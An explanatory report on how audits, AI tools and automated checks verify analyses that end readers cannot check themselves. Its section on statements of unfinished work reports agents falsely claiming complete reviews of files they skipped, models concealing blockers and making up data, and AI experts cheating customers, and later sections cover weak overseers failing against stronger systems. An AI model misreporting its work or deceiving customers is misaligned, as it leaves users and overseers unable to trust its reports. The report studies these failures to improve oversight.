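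The signed opinion gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who use the accounts. To decide what is material, auditors often start from a figure such as 5% of profit before tax. In a company with a pre-tax profit of 2 million, they would look mainly for errors that come to 100,000 or more, alone or together.

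An audit therefore covers less than many readers suppose. If an AI tool moved 30 thousand of revenue from Shop B to Shop C, the company's accounts could still be right, because they need not show each shop separately. The owner could have a clean audit opinion and still close the wrong shop.

Auditors must also be independent. They must have no stake in the result and give outsiders no good reason to suspect that they do, so they may not own shares in a client, for example. But the company being audited pays the fee, and the investors who rely on the opinion do not oversee the auditor day to day or see the work. An auditor who objects too often may lose the client. Rules and agreements reduce this pressure without removing it. In Britain, the four largest firms agreed to separate their audit practices from their other services, according to the *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026)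 by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the country's audit regulator.

### How often American auditors fall short

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies, every year if they have more than 100 such clients and at least every three years otherwise. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed the opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. The table is based on figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

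| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| These "Big Four" together | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
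| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

Smaller firms' audits are deficient more often. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), which covers parts of more than 800 audits by 171 firms, estimates that 39% were deficient, down from 46% the year before. The rate was 61% among firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years and that are outside the global networks. In a separate programme for auditors of brokerage firms, inspectors selected 103 audits at 61 firms in 2025 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits*, 2026) and faulted 66% of them (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog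 Says*, 2026).

Inspectors mostly choose audits where they expect trouble and then look at the hardest parts, so these percentages do not mean that a third or more of American accounts are wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how much the choice of audits matters at one firm. Over three years, at most four of the 34 EY audits that the PCAOB picked at random were deficient (12%), compared with at least 39 of the other 153 (25%), though a gap of this size could be due to chance.

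A deficiency also means that the auditor lacked evidence, which does not prove that the accounts are wrong. If an auditor never asks the bank to confirm a balance, the balance may still be right. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession, points out that there was only one restatement (a correction of published accounts) among the 312 inspections in 2025 at the six largest firms. But that count is a minimum, because inspectors see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but not its books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong.

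One common deficiency is that auditors rely on data or reports without testing them enough. This is like checking a chart only against the table behind it. It happened in five of EY's 2024 audits and was among the most common deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025.

### Better audits or gentler inspectors

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the latest figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, not 8%. Chance would produce a fall as large as the one from 20% to 8% about once in 14,000 times. (The AI model Claude did this calculation, and Kramer checked it.)

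Kramer suspects that the rates fell because of the regulator rather than better audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, and the board can then change the report. A year earlier, all four reports had carried the same date. This time the dates spanned nine weeks, and the report on EY, whose rate fell furthest, came last. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY. Kramer admits that this explanation piles one speculation on another, but finds a sudden improvement at all four firms even harder to believe.

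The calculation rules out luck, but it cannot show whether audits improved, inspections became gentler, or the PCAOB chose different audits to inspect. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. Other evidence is mixed. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half, but it completed most of those cases under its previous chair, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Deficiency rates had also begun to fall under the previous board, whose staff credited more on-site work, better training and closer supervision.

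There was no such improvement worldwide. Audit regulators in many countries pool their results for the six largest global networks, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35% of inspected audits had at least one finding in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. Those regulators apply different standards, so the comparison does not prove the PCAOB did anything wrong. But investors cannot tell whether American audits improved, because they cannot check the inspections either. Kramer suggests that companies ask their auditors for the draft reports and for anything that changed before publication, but most shareholders have no way to ask.

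### The British results

The FRC grades each audit it inspects. The table shows the share that were good or needed only limited improvements.

| Inspection year | Six largest firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 74% | 22% |
| 2022/23 | 76% | 38% |
| 2023/24 | 74% | 21% |
| 2024/25 | 86% | 38% |
| 2025/26 | 83% | 46% |

The FRC inspected 116 audits in the latest year, 103 of them at the six largest firms, so the 46% for the other firms is based on only 13 audits. Three of the 116 needed significant improvements, down from ten of 120 the year before. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each reached at least 89%, while BDO stayed at 50%.

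The FRC also inspected some lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between them and the high-risk ones. If that is right, the failures in Britain do not come mainly from inspectors picking difficult cases.

Inspectors most often found fault with tests for impairment, a fall in an asset's value that the accounts must show. They found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment, usually because auditors had not questioned managers' assumptions enough. After investigating their failures, the firms blamed reliance on the previous year's work, familiarity with the client, and senior reviewers who came in too late. So even trained professionals with a legal duty to be sceptical fall into habits much like those of people who accept an AI system's answer.

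### A recalculation that could not fail

A check that uses the same assumptions as the work can be worth little, as a recent case shows. In July 2026, the PCAOB revoked the registration of the Hong Kong firm Zhen Hui, barred its managing partner and imposed a $60,000 penalty, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (2026). The case concerned six audits of three companies. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Hong Kong Audit Firm and Managing Partner* (2026) reports that the firm and the partner settled without admitting or denying the findings.

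Goodwill made up about half of one client's total assets. Goodwill arises when a company buys a business for more than its separate assets are worth, and the buyer must later test whether the goodwill has lost value. The client tested this by discounting the cash it expected the business to earn. The auditors repeated the calculation with the client's method and assumptions and compared the results. According to Thomson Reuters, the PCAOB found that they did nothing to judge whether the key assumptions, including revenue growth and the discount rate, were reasonable.

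An invented example shows what was at stake. Suppose a business will earn 10 million in cash next year, and that this amount then grows at a rate g for ever. With a discount rate r, the business is worth

10 / (r − g) million.

| Discount rate | Growth | Value (millions) | If the accounts show 180 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 200 | No loss to report |
| 10% | 2% | 125 | A loss of 55 million |

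An auditor who repeats the division in the top row will get 200 million every time, just as running the AI tool's program again would have confirmed the wrong revenue for Shop C. The auditor could find the problem with the 200 million by comparing the 5% with the company's actual growth in recent years, which needs no advanced mathematics.

The PCAOB found that the auditors had no good grounds for accepting the goodwill figure, but it did not establish that the figure was too high. In an audit of another of the three companies, the working papers did not record who had done the work, who had reviewed it or when, so nobody could tell from them whether a review had taken place.

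Auditors sometimes plan the right check and then don't do it. BDO's Brazilian firm planned to test manual journal entries, which are changes that employees make directly in the ledger, because they carried a heightened risk of fraud. It did not run the test, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Brazilian Audit Firm for Audit Failures and Quality Control Violations* (2026). The audit firm also settled without admitting or denying the findings.

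The sanction for the 2020 Brazilian audit came in July 2026. *FRC fines Deloitte £6.05m over Go-Ahead Group audit lapses* (Umesh, 2026) describes an October 2026 fine for audits of a transport company's accounts for 2016 to 2020. Such penalties may make auditors more careful, but they come too late to help anyone who relied on the accounts when buying shares.

### AI inside the audit

Software can remove the need to sample. A sample of 60 invoices has a 45% chance of including an error that affects one invoice in 100, but a program can compare every invoice with a payment. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that search all of a company's journal entries or sales for unusual patterns. By 2026, the FRC was also seeing more tools that score transactions by risk or match them with evidence automatically.

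Checking every entry with a tool creates follow-up work. If the tool marks 1% of two million entries as unusual, somebody has to decide what to do about 20,000 of them. An auditor who looks at only 60 of those is sampling again, though from a group more likely to contain problems.

Generative AI, which writes text, is newer to auditing. Examples in the FRC's guidance include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts, according to ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*. Some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, but the FRC saw only limited use in the audits it inspected in 2025/26.

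The 2025 review examined how the six largest British firms approve and monitor automated tools. All six tested whether a tool worked before releasing it, but none formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Where firms monitored tools at all, they mainly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage licences. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form.

The firms left each audit team to check that the data going into a tool were complete and accurate, and some approval forms did not mention this duty. The check matters even for a tool that has passed a test. The program that combined the three shops' tables, for example, would have passed a test on a product table without duplicates and then counted Shop C's sales twice.

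The review's evidence dates from 2024, and the firms may have improved since. In July 2026, the FRC announced a new review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. Neither the 2025 review nor the 2026 report measures whether AI has made audits better or worse.

Audit firms are less reserved. EY told Ho and Flook that its record US result was a "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and people. That may be true, but the investment also paid for things other than AI, and the rate fell at all six firms while the regulator was changing. EY would have to compare similar audits with and without the tools to isolate their effect.

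AI may also make auditors less independent. In November 2026, the FRC warned that sharing AI-derived insights with a client can threaten an auditor's objectivity, though it did not ban the practice (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). If a company follows its auditor's advice to change how it values stock, the auditor must later judge the results of that advice. The FRC also told firms not to exaggerate their technology to sell more services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

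Regulatory penalties for misusing AI in an audit are hard to find. In the best-known AI penalty at an audit firm, KPMG itself fined a partner about $7,000 for using AI to cheat on a training test about AI, according to Semafor's *Accounting giant KPMG fines partner for using AI to cheat* (2026). Audit penalties can take six years or more, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how well auditors are using AI now.

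Commentators have reached firmer conclusions than the regulators. The opinion article *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) cites recent AI failures at large firms to support serious doubts about AI in auditing. The $290,000 matches the price of Deloitte's Australian welfare review, which was a consulting report. The case is good evidence that a large firm's review can fail, but not that AI has compromised an audit.

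### What an auditor has that a reader lacks

An auditor examines a company's accounts more closely than an investor could, and also has powers and obligations that an investor lacks. An AI checker could have only some of those powers and obligations.

| | Auditor | End reader alone | AI checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Can demand them and refuse to sign without them | Sees the finished report | Sees what somebody connects or uploads |
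| Independence | Partial, because the client pays | Complete | Depends on who built it, instructs it and pays for it |
| Liability | Fines, bans and lawsuits | Bears the loss | None, unless a person or company accepts it |
| Outside inspection | Regulators reopen some files | None | Possible before and after use |

An AI checker could help most with access to records. If connected to the ledger and the bank, it could compare every sale with a payment overnight. But if a manager uploads only some of the files, the checker may not know that others exist, and it cannot threaten to resign. A human auditor who suspects missing records can ask the bank, question employees and withhold the audit opinion.

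A check by a separate AI system is not necessarily independent. In Erlei's experiments, AI experts instructed to maximise their own earnings cheated customers unless they were liable. An AI checker chosen and instructed by the seller of an analysis would have a similar weakness to an auditor paid by the client, and the risk of losing a licence would not deter it as it does an auditor. Under the FRC's guidance, the human auditor remains responsible whatever tools the firm uses, so AI can do some of the checking but cannot take on the liability.

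Outsiders can test an AI checker much more thoroughly than a human auditor. Inspectors read an auditor's file months after the work and judge whether the evidence was sufficient. They don't learn the auditor's detection rate, because they don't know how many errors the accounts contained. With an AI checker, they could plant errors in a thousand ledgers, leave another thousand correct, and count the errors it finds and its false alarms.

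Such a test would apply only to the errors it included and the software version it used. Most of the six British firms reapproved a tool only after it changed, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. That person may not notice when an outside supplier updates the language model behind the tool.

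## Checks an AI system can carry out or hand over, and how well they work

An AI system that produces an analysis can also check parts of it, or give readers something that helps them check it. In Lijo's model, both shorten the time it takes to find an error, which makes checking worthwhile for people who would otherwise skip it. But readers with no technical skill benefit only if the error appears in a form they can recognise, such as two totals that should match but don't. If the check produces a formula or a log, they need an expert to read it.

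| Measure | What a reader without technical skill can do | What takes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation and tests | See that two totals differ | Explain the difference, judge whether the tests could have failed |
| Links to sources | Compare a figure with an invoice or a table | Judge whether the source supports the conclusion |
| Live formulas and a log | Change an input and watch the total | Read the formulas and the log |
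| Statement of assumptions and gaps | Compare it with what they meant to ask | Notice what the statement leaves out |
| Confidence or refusal | Decide whether to get help | Test whether the confidence is justified |
| Review by a second AI model | Pass its objections on | Sort the valid objections from the false alarms |
| Training for checkable answers | Follow a simpler argument | Test whether it makes people's verdicts more accurate |

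### Reconciliation and executable tests

An executable test is a short program that checks whether a condition holds. After combining the three shops' sales with the product table, the AI tool could run four such tests before showing the owner anything. The sales file again has 2,400 rows, and revenue is in thousands.

| Test | Expected | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combined table has as many rows as the sales file | 2,400 | 2,700 | Fails |
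| No product code appears twice in the product table | 0 | 1 | Fails |
| Total revenue equals the ledger total | 240 | 270 | Fails |
| The shops' revenues add up to the total in the report | 270 | 270 | Passes |

Counting rows and looking for duplicates requires only the files the owner uploaded. Comparing against the ledger requires a figure from outside those files, but it can also reveal that a week of sales is missing, which a row count would not. Checking that the shops' figures add up to the total proves nothing here, because both numbers come from the same faulty table.

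The owner can use the result without understanding joins. The tool can report that its figures total 270 thousand while the ledger shows 240 thousand, and withhold the chart until someone explains the gap. It can also name the duplicated product.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence that can support an AI system's claims. Formal proofs that a program can check come first, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. A model's own opinion is in the lowest group. In 2023, for example, the developers of ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from flawed ones. Ding and colleagues find that AI agents that turn data into reports still mostly grade their own work.

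Reconciling figures against separately recorded totals catches nearly every sizeable error that changes those totals, but misses errors that don't, such as revenue moved from one shop to another. The detection rate therefore depends on the kind of error. Figures can also match the totals but answer the wrong question if the tool misinterpreted the request.

False alarms arise when the two totals measure different things. With a 20% sales tax, for instance, true sales of 240 thousand appear as 288 thousand in a file that includes the tax. An accountant can set up the adjustment once, and a program can repeat the comparison every month. Allowing a small difference also prevents false alarms, but a tolerance of 2% would hide errors of up to 4.8 thousand.

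The tests may be too weak. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the supplied checks missed every planted error. A developer can measure how well a set of tests works by planting errors in copies of the data, such as a duplicated product or a deleted week. The developer can then add tests for any errors that were missed before customers rely on the tool.

### Links from figures to their sources

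A tool can link each figure to the page, cell or rows behind it, but whether the link exposes an error can depend on where it leads. If the 90 thousand for Shop C links to the combined table, the owner will find rows that add up to 90 thousand. A link to the original sales file, filtered for Shop C, would reveal the error, because those rows add up to 60 thousand.

Sources can help people to judge AI answers, but most readers do not open them. If readers open 12% of the links in a report, the rate at which ChatGPT's users clicked on references, and do so whether or not the figures are right, they see the source of only 12% of the wrong figures. In a report with three wrong figures, the chance that they open at least one of the relevant links is

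1 − 0.88³ = 0.32, or 32%.

They must then also notice the discrepancy.

Software can open every link in a report and confirm that each cited document exists and that the report's numbers match those in the source. This would have caught the invented books in Deloitte's Australian report. Catching a real article cited for a claim it doesn't support takes a reader who understands both the article and the claim.

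Links also cannot reveal omissions, such as the three tenancies left out of the landlord's table, because a missing entry has no link.

### Live formulas and a record of changes

Live formulas recalculate when an input changes, unlike pasted numbers. A log records what the AI system did, including the files it opened, the rows it removed and the programs it ran. For the three shops, a useful log might read as follows:

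- Opened the sales file: 2,400 rows.
- Opened the product table: 301 rows, 300 different product codes.
- Joined the tables by product code: 2,700 rows.
- Added up the amounts by shop.

An analyst would see the duplicate at once, but an owner would probably miss it unless the tool also reported that the number of rows should not have changed.

The owner can tell whether a total is live by changing an input and seeing whether the total changes. But a formula that points to the wrong cell is also live and recalculates the wrong answer every time. In Galletta and colleagues' experiment, seeing the formulas did not help inspectors find more errors.

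The log has a different advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on the model's own account of its work if the surrounding software records it automatically. It also matters for repeating an analysis, since an AI system may take different steps each time. Ding and colleagues reviewed 24 AI research systems, mostly for computer science. The developers had published code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds (starting numbers for random processes) or execution traces (step-by-step logs) needed to reproduce a run. Commercial data tools may do better or worse.

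Logs fail mainly because they are too long. An agent that works for hours can take thousands of steps, and no manager will read them all. The log then helps only if an expert knows what to search for or a program compares it with the agent's report of what it did.

### Statements of assumptions, omissions and unfinished work

In a short statement, an AI system can tell the owner that revenue is before refunds, that one product had two entries, or that the October file would not open. Anyone who knows the business can compare this with what they meant to ask. Clearer steps did not reliably help the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study find flaws, but a statement of gaps has the more modest purpose of telling readers what nobody has done.

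Such statements are often false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's list of pending tasks or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to read in full, and the agents had instructions to report how they had scoped the review. A program then searched the logs and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. A separate AI model compared the agent's report with this record.

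| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

At most 47% of the reports of a complete review were true (366 out of 775), assuming that all 366 agents that opened every file reported one. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed seeded errors at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

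Models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 always addressed the scope of its review, but in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs it falsely claimed to have covered everything. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only eight of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 54. When agents had to delegate work to other agents, coverage improved, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

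Skipping a file can be sensible, since a targeted search may be enough to answer a question, but an AI system misleads the reader when it gives a false account of what it read. The tasks were document and code reviews rather than data analyses, though a workbook with many sheets could also lead an AI system to stop early.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests both models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that the two models otherwise performed much like their predecessor on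 most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that two months earlier OpenAI had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

It is more reliable to have a program write part of the statement from the log. The program can list every file the agent never opened and every step that ended in an error message, but not assumptions the model made without recording them, such as that "revenue" meant revenue before refunds. Reconciliation can reveal some concealed gaps. If the October file held 20 thousand of sales and the tool left it out without reporting it, an otherwise correct total would be 220 thousand and would not match the ledger.

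### Confidence statements and refusals

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. A reader without technical skill could act on a well-calibrated system's confident answers and take the others to an expert.

Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, which answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers adjusted the stated confidence using questions whose answers they knew. They then computed its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The adjusted confidence scored 0.174. Stating 69% for every question, roughly the model's overall success rate, would have scored about 0.21. The stated confidence therefore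 contained some information, but not much, since right and wrong answers came with similar levels of confidence. When the researchers used it to decide which questions to hand to people, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

Handing over a question helps only if the person can answer it. GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of the questions it was least confident about, which made up about an eighth of the total, and people without help did even worse on them. Declining to answer those questions would have raised the model's accuracy only to roughly 73%.

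People did better when the model gave them smaller tasks. GPT-5-mini split each difficult question into parts, answered them, and asked people for help with the parts where its confidence was below 80%. Human accuracy on these questions rose by 10 percentage points for factual searches and by 25 points for questions about long texts. It did not rise for detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether someone was lying. Smaller tasks could also help a shop owner, who might struggle to judge a revenue analysis but easily tell whether two product entries are the same item.

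Newer models may be better calibrated, but the figures developers publish often measure something other than calibration. A common one is the hallucination rate, the share of answers or claims that are false. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Each rate is an average over OpenAI's test, so an owner can't use it to tell whether the 90 thousand for Shop C is false.

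A refusal can be more useful than a percentage when something essential is missing. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the agent should have asked for the missing record of which employees had left instead of inventing it. A program can enforce some refusals by checking that the required data exist before the model starts. But a tool that refuses too often will lose users to one that always produces a chart.

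### Review by a second model

Many people already ask one AI system to check another's work. *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, presented by Ribes, Szende and colleagues at the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2026, shows that how well this can work depends on the kind of error. The researchers planted 72 errors in a real cost-effectiveness model for a cancer treatment, a workbook with 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed copies that each contained one error, as well as a single copy that contained all 72. It reviewed every workbook three times, with plain instructions and no special tools.

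| | One error per workbook | All 72 errors in one workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Found in at least two of three rounds | 58 (81%) | 33 (46%) |
| Found in at least one round | 64 (89%) | 51 (71%) |

For comparison, people found 60% of the errors on average in the spreadsheet experiments that Panko compiled, mostly in far smaller workbooks. However, the second column is a reason not to rely on the 81%. Powell and colleagues found almost six wrong results per workbook on average in their audit, so the detection rate in ordinary use may lie between the rates in the two columns.

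The model found nearly all errors in calculation logic and nearly all numbers typed over formulas. It did worst on copied values and units. In all 14 cases that it missed in at least two rounds, the altered cell held a valid formula with a believable number. For example, a price might be wrong but within the usual range, so finding the mistake would require checking the source document.

A typical review flagged eight cells in a workbook with one seeded error. Some of the other objections may have been valid, since the workbook was a real one and could have had other errors. A health economist can look through eight cells quickly, but someone who cannot read the formulas cannot tell which objections matter.

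Running a second review helps less than one might hope, because the two reviews tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same errors. Two reviewers who each miss 20% give these results:

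| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Ribes and colleagues' counts for workbooks with one error each give a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors their reviewer missed in different rounds. A single round missed about 20% of the errors, and any two rounds both missed 14% on average, rather than the 4% expected if they were independent. Three rounds together missed eight of the 72 errors, while three independent rounds would have been expected to miss fewer than one.

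Those rounds all used the same model, and a different one might miss different errors. But no reviewer, human or AI, can spot a wrong price that looks normal using only the workbook. Giving the second reviewer the source documents should help more than adding a third or fourth reviewer without them. Ribes and colleagues expect source documents to narrow the gap, but conclude that human quality control "remains essential". They report no detection rate for people, so their results don't show how much a human reviewer would add.

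Lijo tested the opposite situation, in which the reviewer had perfect sources and had to decide whether to use them. An AI model drafted one-page briefs with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. In some drafts, Lijo replaced one figure with a wrong one, such as last year's number or another company's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts and could look up the true figures one line at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600 minutes. Looking up all nine lines took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong.

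In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it checked the figures and no brief went out with an error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 faulty drafts went out with a wrong figure, or 22.5% of all the briefs. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the missed errors added 135 minutes per brief (0.225 × 600).

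The reviewer was able to correct the wrong figure, and did so every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Its failures came from doing the arithmetic with a false number. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% was unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong.

Withholding the number from the reviewer may work better. In another part of the experiment, the reviewer had no information about the drafter and checked every line of all 20 drafts. A developer could also require a minimum number of lookups. Both remedies add time and expense. Those 20 drafts contained no errors, and drafting and reviewing them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

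The experiment used one reviewer model and short briefs with an exact right answer for each figure, so the 22.5% can't be assumed to hold for other work. But it does show that a tool's good reputation can prevent an effective check of its output. Asking a second AI system to "double-check this report from our very reliable forecasting tool" may make that system less likely to examine the report.

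### Training models for weaker judges

Developers can train a model to give answers that are easier to check, rather than add reviewers. This idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept it. Some claims are much easier to check than to discover. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

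In a prover–verifier game, one model (the prover) learns to write solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) learns to judge them. The prover also practises writing wrong solutions that look right, so that the verifier gets better at rejecting them. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues found that this training made solutions easier for people to check in limited time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

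The training had a side effect known as the legibility tax, a loss of accuracy when one model has to be both correct and easy to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models, a solver that finds the answer and a translator that rewrites the solution to make it easier to verify. Because the solver doesn't change, neither does its accuracy. The rewritten solutions looked easier to check, but the researchers left tests with people to future work.

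These games also offer weaker protection than a true interactive proof. A proof system is sound if the verifier will rarely accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. A trained verifier may perform well on average and still fail against an unfamiliar kind of wrong answer, and the person reading the solution also makes mistakes. Amit and colleagues' Self-Proving Models, from 2025, come closer to an interactive proof. Each time such a model answers, a fixed, human-written program checks the answer by querying the model. This works only for problems where someone can write such a program, which excludes questions such as whether a company should close a shop.

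In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. If one system claimed that Shop C earned more than Shop B, its opponent could point to the product that appears twice. The owner would then have to compare two entries instead of searching thousands of rows. A reader with no technical skill can follow a debate that evidence like this can settle, but not one about which forecasting method suits the data. Debate also doesn't help if neither system has noticed the duplicate.

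In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about texts that the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to judge. Debate again helped the human judges, but in most settings it gave the weaker models no comparable gain, and in some it made them less accurate.

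*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate. The judge reads a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's arguments, then scores the answer for use in training. A specific answer with specific objections may be easier for a weak model to judge than a contest between two long arguments, though the two studies also differ in subject.

Debate probably becomes less effective as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. For a given gap in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it failed more often as the stronger system improved. This should be less of a problem in a dispute over a duplicated product, because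 the owner can look at the two entries however clever the debating systems are.

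## Who should carry the burden of verification

An AI tool can take seconds to run a check its user has never heard of, but someone still has to decide that the check is necessary and answer for the result. The burden of verification includes both doing the checks and being responsible for making sure they are done, and these can fall to different parties. For example, a program can compare two totals, while an accountant or a software company is liable if nobody compares them.

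### The case for testing before handover

The case for giving the AI system more of this burden has three premises:

- Many end readers cannot check the analysis.
- The system can run many checks more cheaply than they can.
- Whoever can prevent an error most cheaply should do so.

If all three are true, the system should not hand over work that it has not tested.

Readers can learn to check analyses. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed nearly twice as many faults after seeing how their earlier programs had failed, and a shop owner could learn in minutes to compare a total with the till records. But each reader has to learn separately. If 10,000 owners each spend an hour learning to look for duplicated products, they spend 10,000 hours in total, whereas a developer might build the same test into the tool in 100 hours and protect all of them. Readers would still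 need to supply information the tool lacks, such as whether they want revenue before or after refunds.

Another objection is that a system's checks miss the same errors the system does, but this applies much more to a model's opinion of its own work than to a row count. Lack of access to records is the bigger limit on low-effort checking. A tool without access to the ledger cannot compare anything with it, so some errors are still easiest for the owner to catch using the till records.

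The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider in 1970. If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, that party has a reason to prevent it. This reasoning does not work for an AI system, because nobody can sue it, fine it or strike it off a professional register. A person or company has to pay instead. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong information from its website chatbot, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger who had received it. The premise therefore supports having the system do the work while a person or company is liable, a rule that also made Erlei's markets far more efficient.

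One objection to the conclusion is that people may stop checking once they see the word "verified". Suppose a reader finds a share r of the errors and the tool's tests find a share s. If the reader stops checking, the share of errors that escapes changes from 1 − r to 1 − s, so the label does harm whenever s is smaller than r. For example, if the tests find 40% of errors, an accountant who would have found 60% but relies on the label instead lets through 60% rather than 40%. If the accountant kept checking, and the two missed errors independently, only 24% would escape. A shop owner who finds almost nothing gains from the same tests whether or not they keep checking, unless they stop asking an accountant because of the label. A label that names the tests ("the total matches the ledger; nobody has checked the growth rate") should do less harm than a tick, but warnings and explanations have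 had mixed results, which is a reason to test this too.

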